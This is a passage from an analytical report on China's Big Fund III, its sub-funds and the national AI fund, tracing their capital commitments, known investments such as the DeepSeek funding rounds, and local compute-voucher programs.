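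It is less clear how long Big Fund III itself will last, since neither bank filing gives a closing date. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, gives 15 years for the Big Fund's "overall plan", in a passage about the program that began in 2014. Counted from 2014, the plan would end in 2029, five years before the banks' last payments are due. The 15 years can describe the third phase only if they start in 2024.

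### How the fund divides its money

Big Fund III places much of its capital in sub-funds that have their own managers. Two of these sub-funds opened at the end of 2024, when Big Fund III began operating, and the national AI fund followed in January 2025.

| Sub-fund | Size, in billion yuan | Manager | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxin Dingxin | About 93 | Huaxin Investment Management | Advanced packaging and reusable chip designs |
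| Guotou Jixin | Roughly 70 | A firm under SDIC Venture Capital | Chip-making equipment and materials |
| National AI fund | 60.06 | Guozhi Investment | Computing power, algorithms, data and applications |

Guotou Jixin's size, about 67 billion yuan, is an estimate. *China's Big Fund Phase 3* (Li) puts the money committed at launch at 160 billion yuan, which appears to be rounded, and subtracting Huaxin Dingxin's 93 billion leaves 67 billion.

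Huaxin Investment Management has managed the Big Fund since 2014. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive with bribery in March 2024, two months before the third phase was registered (Lim, 2024, *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*). A second manager handles part of the new money, possibly in response to that scandal, though no official has said so.

The second manager's identity comes from a stock-exchange filing by Piotech (拓荆科技), *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025), about Guotou Jixin's plan to buy into one of Piotech's subsidiaries. SDIC Venture Capital, which is linked to the State Development and Investment Corporation, a central state holding company, controls both Guotou Jixin's manager and the manager of a fund that already owned Piotech shares. A director and a supervisor whom that older fund had nominated therefore abstained from the vote. State funds with different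 names can thus have managers under the same control, so a business they invest in may have fewer independent investors than its shareholder list suggests.

Accounts of each sub-fund's purpose have changed. Around the time of the launch, Shilov expected the first 93 billion yuan to go to makers of equipment and materials. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, assigns equipment and materials to Guotou Jixin. It assigns Huaxin Dingxin advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and chip designs that other companies can license. The later account is more reliable because it draws on the sub-funds' disclosed investments. But ijiwei had found only two by Huaxin Dingxin, which could still invest in other areas.

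TrendForce's August 2026 article also mentions an arm for AI computing chips, without naming it. That arm is most likely the national AI fund, whose official remit begins with computing power. The article does not mention a fourth sub-fund.

The three sub-funds account for roughly 220 billion yuan, a little under two-thirds of Big Fund III. That leaves about 120 billion for new sub-funds, management costs and direct purchases. At least one direct purchase is public. In December 2025, Big Fund III agreed to take 8.361 percent of SMIC South, chipmaker SMIC's advanced-production subsidiary, according to Zhitong Finance's *SMIC (688981.SH): SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025). Counting only the sub-funds would therefore miss some of Big Fund III's spending.

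### The national AI fund

The national AI fund was registered in Shanghai on 17 January 2025 as a limited partnership with 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.3 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The date comes from Fundable, an investor database that draws on Chinese company registers. Washington had tightened its export controls on advanced chips only days earlier, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The decision to set up the fund probably came before the tightening, because negotiating a partnership of this size normally takes months.

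About three months later, Zhang Jianhua, deputy head of planning at MIIT, the industry ministry, described the fund at a meeting in Shenzhen. The ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, then confirmed at a news conference that the ministry had founded the fund jointly with the Ministry of Finance, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025).

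The fund covers the whole AI supply chain, and its stated fields are computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Officials have not published how much each will receive. Zhang Jianhua singled out embodied AI (systems that perceive and act in the physical world, often as robots) as an effective way to turn AI into products that sell. These priorities fit the policy of spreading AI through the economy better than they fit a race to AGI.

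Big Fund III is the only limited partner and promised 60 billion yuan. The remaining 60 million yuan, 0.1 percent of the total, presumably comes from the state-backed manager, Guozhi Investment, since The Star describes the fund as a joint venture between Guozhi and Big Fund III. A general partner usually contributes a small sum so that some of its own money is at risk.

Zhang Jianhua gave the fund a 13-year horizon, which would take it to early 2038, and called it "patient capital". It is supposed to invest early, in small companies and in frontier technology. Its 60.06 billion yuan averages 4.6 billion a year over 13 years, probably with more in the early years. Small deals also limit how fast it can spend. At a hypothetical 100 million yuan each, the fund would need 600 investments to use up its capital. Otherwise it would have to make some much larger investments, for instance in chip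 companies, which would depart from its stated aim of investing early and in small companies.

### Adding up the promises

The owners have promised the two funds a total of 344.06 billion yuan. Adding the 344 billion for Big Fund III to the 60.06 billion for the national AI fund gives about 404 billion, but that counts 60 billion twice, once as money that the 19 shareholders owe Big Fund III and again as money that Big Fund III owes the AI fund.

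ICBC promised Big Fund III 21.5 billion yuan for 6.25 percent of its shares. Big Fund III in turn promised the AI fund 60 billion yuan, so ICBC's indirect share of that commitment is 3.75 billion. This is part of the bank's 21.5 billion, so it owes nothing extra. By the same arithmetic, the indirect share of the six banks together is almost 20 billion yuan and that of the Ministry of Finance is about 10.5 billion.

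The double counting grows with each sub-fund included. Listing Big Fund III and its three sub-funds separately gives a total of more than 560 billion yuan. If Big Fund III supplies nearly all the capital of the other two sub-funds, as it does for the AI fund, that total is over 60 percent too high. City money can also be counted twice. Guosheng's stake is part of the 344 billion yuan, and a study of Shanghai's own spending on chips could reasonably include it too. Anyone who combines national and local totals has to subtract it from one of them.

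A fund can also raise more than its registered capital. The first Big Fund had registered capital of 98.72 billion yuan, according to 鄒, but it raised 138.7 billion, according to Lim. The third phase could likewise raise more money later.

### What the owners have paid

The founding records show that 19 institutions made binding promises and how much each promised. These promises are stronger evidence than a target in a speech, because a Chinese company can demand the money from a shareholder that misses its deadline. The records do not show how much anyone has transferred, and the later reports by TrendForce and Zhitong Finance do not include that figure for Big Fund III either.

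Press reports often treat promised capital as money already paid. Taipei Times (2024) called the Ministry of Finance's 60 billion yuan "paid-in" capital four days after the fund's registration. But 60 billion is exactly the ministry's 17.44 percent share of the registered total, so the newspaper was almost certainly reporting the promise. The Standard wrote that the fund had "amassed" 344 billion yuan, although the banks gave themselves ten years to pay that same week. Li's report called the 160 billion yuan at launch an investment, and Zhang wrote that Big Fund III had "injected" 60 billion into the AI fund. These were much more likely commitments too, because if both sums had been paid, the owners would have had to pay in some 220 billion yuan within the first year, far more than their agreement required by then.

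China's company register is a more promising source on payments than the shareholders' annual reports. Each bank has to account for the shares it owns, but a bank of ICBC's size can include an instalment of a few billion yuan in a broad category of equity investments without naming the fund. Companies have to file a yearly report with the register that covers what each shareholder has promised and what it has paid. Big Fund III's report would show how much its owners had transferred to the fund, but not how much had reached a chip company.

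Completed investments provide an indirect check on how much capital Big Fund III's owners have paid in. A fund has much less time to pay for shares it has agreed to buy than its owners have to pay in their capital. In the Piotech deal, each investor had to transfer its full contribution within five working days after the closing conditions were met. A new fund has hardly any sale proceeds, so it must first collect most of that cash from its owners. The total that Big Fund III and its sub-funds have paid for shares, excluding transfers from Big Fund III to its own sub-funds, is therefore an approximate minimum for Big Fund III's paid-in capital.

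## Filings and register changes: what the two funds have bought

Big Fund III's first known purchase came more than eight months after it began operating. On 12 September 2025, the toolmaker Piotech disclosed that the fund would invest in one of its subsidiaries. Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) identified the deal as the fund's first. The planned investment was 450 million yuan, about 0.13 percent of the fund's registered capital.

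By early December 2026, at least 15 purchases by Big Fund III, its sub-funds and the national AI fund were public. The reported sums for five of them total about 3.7 billion yuan, or 1.1 percent of Big Fund III's registered capital. Two stakes in chip factories could add 10 billion yuan, though the funds may not have paid all of that yet.

### The known deals

A dash in the table means that no figure is available. Stakes and sums marked "calculated" follow from other published figures.

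| Date | Vehicle | Target | Sum | Stake | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Guotou Jixin | Piotech Jianke, chip-bonding machines | 450 million yuan | About 13% (calculated) | Company filing, trade press |
| November 2025 | Big Fund III, sub-fund unknown | Nantong Crystal, chip-making materials | – | – | Trade press |
| December 2025 | Big Fund III itself | SMIC South, advanced chip production | $843 million of registered capital (calculated) | 8.361% | Company filing |
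| March 2026 | Probably the national AI fund | Galbot, humanoid robots | Part of $362 million | – | Trade press |
| June 2026 | National AI fund | DeepSeek, AI models | About 980 million yuan | 0.28% | Register, press |
| July 2026 | Guotou Jixin | Shenyang Zhengxin, owner of a parts supplier | – | – | Register |
| By August 2026 | Huaxin Dingxin | Tiansui Xinyuan, image-processing designs | 300 million yuan | 31.58% | Trade press |
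| By August 2026 | Huaxin Dingxin | Anhui Juhe, chip packaging | – | 18% | Trade press |
| By August 2026 | Probably the national AI fund | YunSilicon, networking chips | – | – | Trade press |
| By August 2026 | Probably the national AI fund | TsingMicro, AI chips | – | – | Trade press |
| By August 2026 | Probably the national AI fund | Beijing Aijieko Xin, AI chips | – | – | Trade press |
| August 2026 | Guotou Jixin | Primarius, chip-design software | 950 million yuan | – | Company filing |
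| 2026 | Big Fund III, sub-fund unknown | AMEC, chip-making machines | More than half of a share placement | – | Company filing |
| October 2026 | Huaxin Dingxin | Hua Hong's new factory company in Wuxi | $626 million of registered capital (calculated) | 15% | Register |
| October 2026 | National AI fund | DeepSeek, AI models | About 1 billion yuan | About 0.39% in total (calculated) | Press, consistent with register |

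Company filings are the best evidence of what the funds have bought. A listed Chinese company that places new shares has to publish the buyers, the price and the number of shares. The company register is weaker evidence, because an entry can establish that a fund became a shareholder without giving the price. Commercial data services such as Tianyancha and Qichacha republish the entries, and most news of these deals starts there. Trade articles sometimes add a sum, usually without giving a source.

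Dates in the register can also mislead, because a company normally updates its entry after a deal closes, and the money may have moved weeks earlier. DeepSeek's funding round closed in June 2026, but the new shareholders appeared in the register in July.

It is sometimes unclear which fund made an investment, because English headlines often use "Big Fund" for any vehicle connected with the program, including the national AI fund. The table assigns Galbot and the three AI chip companies to the AI fund because they match its official fields, but the articles reporting those deals don't name that fund.

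### Machines, materials and design software

Guotou Jixin, the sub-fund for equipment and materials, has been the most active part of Big Fund III, according to TrendForce. *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026), an article on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives Guotou Jixin's registered capital as 71.07 billion yuan, slightly more than the 67 billion implied by the rounded total at its launch.

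Its first target, Piotech Jianke, makes machines for hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly to each other without solder. Memory makers can use the technique to stack chips into high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The subsidiary wanted to raise about 1 billion yuan. *China's Big Fund*, a collection of reports by the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, values it at 2.5 billion yuan. If that figure excludes the new money, 450 million yuan bought roughly 13 percent of the company. The deal had a short payment deadline, so it is one of those where the cash has most likely left the fund.

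Three later investments helped Chinese companies buy other companies. In one, Big Fund III money bought more than half of the share placement that funded AMEC's purchase of a maker of polishing tools, which factories use to flatten silicon wafers between production steps. AMEC is one of China's largest makers of chip-production machines.

The Primarius placement is the best-documented purchase of the three. Primarius sells software for designing chips, a field American companies lead. In August 2026 it issued 26,978,417 new shares at 38.92 yuan each, raising 1.05 billion yuan. The sub-fund Guotou Jixin bought 24,409,044 of them, about 90.5 percent of the issue, for 950 million yuan. The only other buyer was a railway development fund from Hubei province. Bidding set the price 38.8 percent above the minimum the rules allowed.

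Primarius raised the money while taking over one chip-design company, 锐成芯微, and buying 45.64 percent of another, 纳能微. An analyst at Soochow Securities expected the new capital to support research and expansion. Any money that goes to the sellers of the two companies transfers ownership of existing designs, and whether it leads to new ones depends on what the sellers do next.

The third investment gave Guotou Jixin a share of Compart, a Singapore-based supplier of parts that control gas flow in chip-making machines. According to 凤凰网's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), the parts maker Fortune Precision (富创精密) and several co-investors funded a holding company, Shenyang Zhengxin. That company funded a subsidiary, which borrowed another 1 billion yuan from banks and took control of Compart's Chinese parent in May 2025. Compart has more than 70 percent of the world market for one type of flow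 component, so the purchase gave the buyers a strong position in a field that foreign companies had long dominated.

Guotou Jixin appeared among Shenyang Zhengxin's shareholders on 30 July 2026, the same day the company's registered capital rose from 100,000 yuan to about 11.34 million. But the company's investors had already paid 2.17 billion yuan by May 2025, roughly 190 times as much. Estimating Guotou Jixin's spending from the registered capital would therefore give a figure too low by two orders of magnitude.

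It is also unclear when Guotou Jixin invested. The co-investors paid 1.57 billion of the 2.17 billion yuan, and the July 2026 entry doesn't show whether Guotou Jixin was one of them. If it was, it spent money in the spring of 2025, months before the Piotech deal that is generally counted as the first. Or it could have bought its stake later from someone else, in which case the money went to that seller.

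The one known purchase in materials dates from November 2025, when DIGITIMES reported an investment in Nantong Crystal. In June 2025, DIGITIMES had reported that the fund planned to concentrate on lithography and chip-design software. The purchase of Primarius fits that plan, but none of the 15 known purchases is in a lithography company. Lithography machines are the part of the production line where China depends most on foreign technology. A lithography company might well prefer to keep a state investment quiet because publicity could bring American sanctions, so the lack of a known purchase is weak evidence that the fund has not invested in one.

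### The factory in Wuxi

In October 2026, Huaxin Dingxin became a shareholder in a company that the chipmaker Hua Hong had founded a year earlier for a new factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai. 第一财经's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026), a report from the business news service Yicai, lists the stakes shown in the register. Hua Hong Semiconductor took 25 percent, a Wuxi investment company 20 percent, Huaxin Dingxin 15 percent and a national policy-finance vehicle 14 percent. The Hua Hong subsidiary that already owned the company keeps 26 percent, which leaves the Hua Hong group with a 51 percent majority.

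The company's registered capital rose from $6.68 million to $4.17 billion. Huaxin Dingxin's 15 percent share of that is about $626 million, or 4.25 billion yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. This would be the sub-fund's largest known investment, about 14 times the 300 million yuan it put into Tiansui Xinyuan.

The register entry records the capital that Huaxin Dingxin has promised to pay. Under China's revised Company Law, shareholders of a limited company normally have up to five years to pay in new capital, so the last instalment could come as late as 2031. A factory's owners have good reason to spread their payments, because the expensive machines arrive after construction. The fund may have paid only part of the sum so far, or none of it.

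This company's registered capital is a reasonable guide to the eventual cost. The company was almost an empty shell before October, so the new shareholders probably paid, or will pay, about one dollar for each dollar of registered capital. SMIC South, however, was already running when Big Fund III agreed to take its stake, and investors in a working factory usually pay more than the registered value of their shares. The stake corresponds to $843 million (5.7 billion yuan at the same rate) of SMIC South's $10.08 billion in registered capital, but the purchase price may be higher.

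In August 2026, two months before the Wuxi deal, TrendForce relayed an analysis by ijiwei which found that Big Fund III had stopped funding mature factories, those that make chips with older processes. The deal fits poorly with that finding because Hua Hong specializes in mature processes. The register entry doesn't specify what the Wuxi factory will make, but a sudden move by Hua Hong into the most advanced chips would be surprising.

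The description was fair when ijiwei published its analysis. The fund's only known factory investment then was in SMIC South, which does advanced production. DIGITIMES also found no sign of the Big Fund in a $2.9 billion expansion that the memory maker YMTC registered in September 2025. Investors from Hubei province funded it, although the Big Fund's first two phases each own more than 11 percent of YMTC. In November 2026, after the Wuxi deal, DIGITIMES reported that Big Fund III was shifting toward large-scale manufacturing in 12-inch factories, which process the largest standard wafers, and toward acquisitions of equipment makers.

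It may be a change of strategy, or the fund may have done its small deals first because a factory takes longer to negotiate. One factory is little evidence for either explanation. Huaxin Dingxin usually invests in packaging and reusable designs, but it bought into a chip factory, so a sub-fund's specialty is a poor guide to where it will invest.

The change also affects how much Huaxin Dingxin can invest. Packaging and design companies are small, and the fund could hardly spend 93 billion yuan on them at 300 million yuan a time, but a few factories could use the whole amount.

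### Chips and robots in the national AI fund

TrendForce describes three chip investments by Big Fund III's AI computing arm. YunSilicon makes chips that move data between processors, which large training clusters need in great numbers. TsingMicro's chips do calculations inside or next to the memory, which saves energy, and some run language models on phones and other devices. Beijing Aijieko Xin develops general-purpose AI accelerators, the type of chip that competes most directly with Nvidia's. According to ijiwei, the arm backs different technical approaches to spread its risk.

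The amounts invested in the three companies are not available. All three design chips and would need a factory such as SMIC's to make them. If Chinese factories cannot make more advanced chips, funding another designer mostly adds a competitor for the same production lines.

In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported a $362 million investment (about 2.5 billion yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar) in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots. The headline attributed the investment to the "Big Fund". The amount appears to be the whole funding round, and the state fund's share is unknown. The national AI fund is the most likely state investor, given the official emphasis on robots.

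### DeepSeek's first round

Until 2026, DeepSeek took no outside money and relied on profits from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the change to the cost of computing capacity and a wish to improve employee benefits.

The Big Fund did not lead DeepSeek's first funding round, despite speculation before it closed that it would, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Liang, the founder, was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of the roughly 51 billion raised. *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (Read), citing the American technology site The Information, reports that Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase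 and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The national AI fund invested 1 billion.

The register confirms that the AI fund took part in DeepSeek's first funding round. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that two new shareholders joined DeepSeek's main company in July. The AI fund held about 0.28 percent, and a partnership that pooled the outside investors' money held 8.52 percent.

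A filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, gives a way to check the price of the AI fund's DeepSeek stake. Korrun was a listed company, so it had to tell its shareholders that it had put 40 million yuan into an investment fund, which spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. Those figures value DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan and the AI fund's 0.28 percent at about 982 million. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts the AI fund's contribution at about 980 million yuan, so the "1 billion" in other reports is evidently a rounded figure.

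The AI fund got better terms than the private investors. The private investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years. In return, they got access to financial information and priority in later rounds. The AI fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to Read.

That exception matters less than it may seem. A shareholder with 0.28 percent of the votes cannot block any decision, and Liang kept control. A special agreement could give the state more power than its shares do, such as a veto or a board seat, but none of these reports mentions one. The absence of a lock-up could simply reflect the rules for public money, since a state fund must be able to exit an investment when its own term ends.

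### DeepSeek's second round

Within weeks, DeepSeek was planning another round. It first aimed for 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. As *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) points out, these sums come from press reports, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them, nor does the register contain them. The register does list the investors. In November 2026, a second partnership, with 31 new members, was listed as owning 17.265 percent of DeepSeek.

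State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The national AI fund supplied nearly all of that 2 percent. Most of the state money in the second round came from state-owned companies and financial institutions.

中金在线's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026) lists each member's share of the new partnership. Tencent's 9.5653 percent cost 10 billion yuan, according to press reports. If the other members paid the same price per percentage point, their shares cost the following sums.

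| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Estimated sum, in billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Citic Securities | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.7826% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.9131% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.5974% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Not a member | 1.0 |

The estimates total 28.7 billion yuan, and 27 percent of 105.5 billion is 28.5 billion, so the press reports closely match the register.

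Neither the AI fund nor Big Fund III is on the list of 31. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports a second contribution by the AI fund, which the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi puts at another 1 billion yuan. The register contains indirect evidence of this contribution. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4475 million to 19.9187 million yuan, an increase of about 3,471,200 yuan. The new partnership's stake accounts for about 3,439,000 yuan of that, so another investor must have bought the remaining 32,200 yuan.

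Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for about 328,900 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, or roughly 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital. At that price, the missing 32,200 yuan of capital cost about 980 million yuan, the same amount the AI fund paid in June. The partnership was the only new shareholder in reports on the November register change, so the buyer was probably an existing shareholder. The very close match between the amounts suggests that it was the AI fund, but doesn't prove it. If it was, the fund bought directly again and now owns about 0.39 percent of DeepSeek.

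Big Fund III therefore took part in both rounds indirectly. Through the AI fund, its owners ultimately supply nearly all of the 2 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Neither the registers nor the press reports show Big Fund III itself as an investor.

The members of the second partnership again have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that acts as its general partner, and so controls the partnership's whole stake. The reports don't describe the rights attached to the AI fund's second purchase. Direct shares would normally carry votes, as they did in June.

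State investors had to accept DeepSeek's terms like all other investors. 中金在线 reports that at least one stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. DeepSeek also screened the investors behind each fund, rejected some of them, and refused to negotiate with most of those who asked for better terms. In *AI 2027*, the government merges the laboratories and decides what they train. A developer that can turn away state money is in a much stronger position than those laboratories, at least in terms of share ownership. Beijing also has means of control that a shareholder list would not show, such as licenses and limits on travel.

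The state companies also had commercial reasons to take part. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and could offer DeepSeek's models to their customers. Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai. 中金在线 reported that supporting a Chinese model developer was one of several considerations for many investors. Not all of the 28.5 billion yuan should be treated as spending that Beijing ordered. Several of the companies also have private shareholders, who bear part of the cost.

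For AI computing, DeepSeek's funding round could matter more than any purchase by Big Fund III. Zhidongxi, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's most advanced chips kept getting more expensive. State-owned companies and institutions other than the AI fund put in about 27.5 billion yuan, twice the total known value of the stakes Big Fund III and its sub-funds acquired in two years.

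### What the deals add up to

The next table lists purchases with a reported price separately from the stakes in SMIC South and Wuxi, which are shown at their registered value. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Vehicle | Capital | Purchases with a reported price | Share of capital | With the two factory stakes | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guotou Jixin | 71.07 | 1.40 | 2.0% | 1.40 | 2.0% |
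| Huaxin Dingxin | About 93 | 0.30 | 0.3% | 4.55 | 4.9% |
| National AI fund | 60.06 | 1.96 | 3.3% | 1.96 | 3.3% |
| Big Fund III outside these sub-funds | About 120 | 0 | 0% | 5.73 | 4.8% |
| All together | 344.06 | 3.66 | 1.1% | 13.64 | 4.0% |

The lower total, 3.66 billion yuan, is a cautious minimum for what the funds have paid out and an approximate minimum for what Big Fund III's owners have paid in. The first DeepSeek purchase and the Piotech deal are its most certain parts. The least certain is the 300 million yuan for Tiansui Xinyuan, which is based on a single trade report.

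The true figure is almost certainly higher. Eight of the 15 purchases have no usable sum, including those in all three AI chip companies and the AMEC placement. Private companies have no general duty to announce new investors, and many deals become public only because a journalist notices a register entry or another investor is a listed company, as Anhui Korrun was. TrendForce presents its AI chip companies as examples, which implies there are others.

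Stakes that one fund holds through another are even harder to find. The register lists a company's immediate shareholders, so a reader has to trace the investors behind each one. In DeepSeek's second round, for example, one fund from the investment firm Monolith held money from 13 listed companies. If Guotou Jixin invested in a private venture fund, the register would not list it as a shareholder of the companies that fund invested in.

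The higher total, 13.64 billion yuan, may be too high or too low. It may be too high because it includes the full Wuxi stake, of which Huaxin Dingxin may have paid little so far, and any unpaid part of the SMIC South investment. It may be too low because the SMIC South stake may have cost more than its registered value. In the extreme case, DeepSeek's investors paid 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital.

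The five purchases with a reported price average about 730 million yuan. If the eight without a reported price cost the same on average, they would add almost 6 billion yuan and bring the total to roughly 19.5 billion, or 5.7 percent of Big Fund III's capital. Among these eight, the fund's part of the Galbot round cannot exceed 2.5 billion yuan, and if Guotou Jixin was one of the original co-investors in Shenyang Zhengxin, it paid no more than their combined 1.57 billion.

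If the owners had paid in their capital evenly over ten years, the fund would have received 87 billion yuan by now. To have invested all of it, the fund would need to have made another 67 billion yuan of purchases that nobody has reported. Dozens of small deals could go unnoticed, but at 730 million yuan each, it would take more than 90 to reach that total. Larger deals would mostly involve factories, and the big Chinese chipmakers are listed or belong to listed groups that have to disclose such investments. Either the owners have paid in much less than an even share, or a good part of the money is still in the funds' bank accounts.

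## Local rules and payout notices: compute vouchers, electricity discounts and city funds

Unlike the national funds, provinces and cities pay part of companies' bills for rented AI servers, mainly through compute vouchers. Five of them have announced voucher budgets of 100 million to 600 million yuan each. The budgets total about 1.55 billion yuan ($228 million at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), less than half of one percent of Big Fund III's registered capital. No payout total is available for any of the five. City investment companies handle much larger sums, and some places also help data centers with their electricity bills.

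### From application to payment

Shenzhen publishes the most detailed voucher rules. Its vouchers are for training AI models and for the test runs that check the results. The city's science and technology innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), opened a round of applications in October 2025. In March 2026 the same bureau, in a guide from 深圳市科技创新局 (2026), invited providers to redeem the vouchers they had accepted. The process has six steps:

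1. A company, university or research institute signs a contract with a provider on the city's approved list. Its computing bill must reach at least 500,000 yuan a year.
2. It sends the bureau the contract, audited accounts, a tax certificate and proof that the project's leader and two other members work full-time in Shenzhen. It may not hire an agent to apply.
3. The bureau checks the application, publishes a notice and issues the voucher, normally within 60 working days. The voucher covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old. No user can get more than 10 million yuan a year.
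4. The user runs its training jobs and pays its own share of the bill. The provider accepts the voucher for the rest.
5. Once the service is complete, the provider files a claim with invoices, bank records and evidence of what the user trained.
6. The bureau checks again, publishes another notice and pays the provider, with another 60 working days for the procedure.

If a two-year-old company signs a contract for 1 million yuan of computing, the bureau can give it a voucher for up to 500,000 yuan, and the company pays the other 500,000. If the company uses only 800,000 yuan of computing, the city pays at most half, or 400,000. If the bill grows to 1.2 million, the voucher still limits the city's share to 500,000, and the company owes 700,000. A company in its first year could get 600,000 off the original bill.

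The user gets its discount immediately, but the provider must wait for the city to reimburse it. A company that applied by 10 November 2025 could expect its voucher in early February 2026. If its provider finished the job by 12 April and filed a claim in the spring round, the city would pay the provider in July, about eight months after the application. The bureau does not pay for expired vouchers, so a provider that misses the deadline has to absorb the loss or recover it from the customer.

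深圳市科技创新局 (2025) requires providers joining the approved list to have a telecom license, a system that logs how customers use the servers, and at least 300 petaflops of computing power. That is roughly the output of 300 H100s, so medium-sized operators can qualify. The city doesn't limit how many providers it approves.

### What other places offer

Shanghai has the largest announced voucher budget. In July 2025, its economy and informatization commission promised 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, 300 million for AI model vouchers and 100 million for training data vouchers (*上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*). The compute vouchers cover up to 30 percent of the cost of renting computing power. For young, small companies, the city and its districts can together cover the full cost for up to a year. *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (GMT8 Press, March 2026)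 gave a higher figure of 1 billion yuan a year, but that equals the sum of the three voucher types, so the compute budget has probably not grown.

In December 2024, Shenzhen set a ceiling of 500 million yuan a year on vouchers for developing and training AI models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Two months later, Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) linked the same vouchers to 4.5 billion yuan of new funding. That sum is nine times the annual voucher ceiling and presumably covers the city's AI support as a whole rather than the vouchers alone.

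Beijing issued its first compute vouchers in September 2026 as part of an older scheme that lets small technology companies rent laboratory equipment. Beijing Youth Daily's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026) reports a rate of 25 percent. The annual caps are low, at 500,000 yuan for a company in a recognized incubator and 200,000 yuan for other companies.

Three inland governments have also announced compute voucher programs. Hunan province set aside 100 million yuan a year for a program that runs until October 2028 and accepts bills of 50,000 yuan or more (湖南省政府门户网站, *每年最高能领1000万元！湖南算力券这样领*, 2026). Neighboring Jiangxi opened its second round of claims for 2026 in November (邵, *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现*, 2026). Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, announced a 100-million-yuan program in June (第一财经, *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券” 让算力像水电一样用得起*, 2026).

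The next table compares eight programs. The last column applies each program's rate and cap to a bill of 1 million yuan. A dash means no figure is available.

| Place | Announced budget, in yuan | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per user, in yuan | Most a 1-million-yuan bill can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million a year | 50%, or 60% for new companies | 10 million | 500,000 or 600,000 |
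| Shanghai | 600 million | 30%, or up to 100% for young, small companies | No general cap stated | 300,000 or 1 million |
| Hangzhou | 250 million a year | – | – | – |
| Beijing | – | 25% | 200,000 or 500,000 | 200,000 or 250,000 |
| Wenzhou | – | 30% for domestic computing, 10% for other | 500,000 | 300,000 or 100,000 |
| Hunan | 100 million a year | 30% | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Jiangxi | – | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 |
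| Wuhan | 100 million, planned | – | – | – |

A company can get back between 100,000 yuan and the full million on the same bill, depending on where it is, how old it is and whose chips it rents. The Hangzhou figure comes from 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), which raised the city's earlier voucher budget.

Programs also differ in whether the company must pay the full bill first. In Shenzhen and Beijing, the voucher is deducted from the bill, and the provider claims the money later. In Hunan, a company pays the whole bill and applies for a refund in an annual review. Shanghai companies that apply on their own must also provide an audit of bills they have already paid, although the city plans four rounds in 2026 and lets providers apply on their customers' behalf, under the renewal notice from 上海市经济信息化委 (2026). A start-up short of cash may prefer an immediate 25 percent discount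 to a 30 percent refund the following year.

### What the cities have paid

No payout total or recipient count is available for any of the eight programs. For several, the only evidence of payment is that officials have invited claims.

Shenzhen is furthest along in redeeming vouchers. 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) announced the city's third redemption round of 2025, which covered services completed by 30 September, and another round followed in March 2026. After at least four rounds, the city has almost certainly paid out some money. Shanghai's first round of 2026 closed in May. Hunan's company registration platform was due to begin trial operation only at the end of June 2026, so the first yearly review can hardly have produced large payments yet. Beijing's vouchers are valid for up to a year, and much of the money may not be paid out until 2027.

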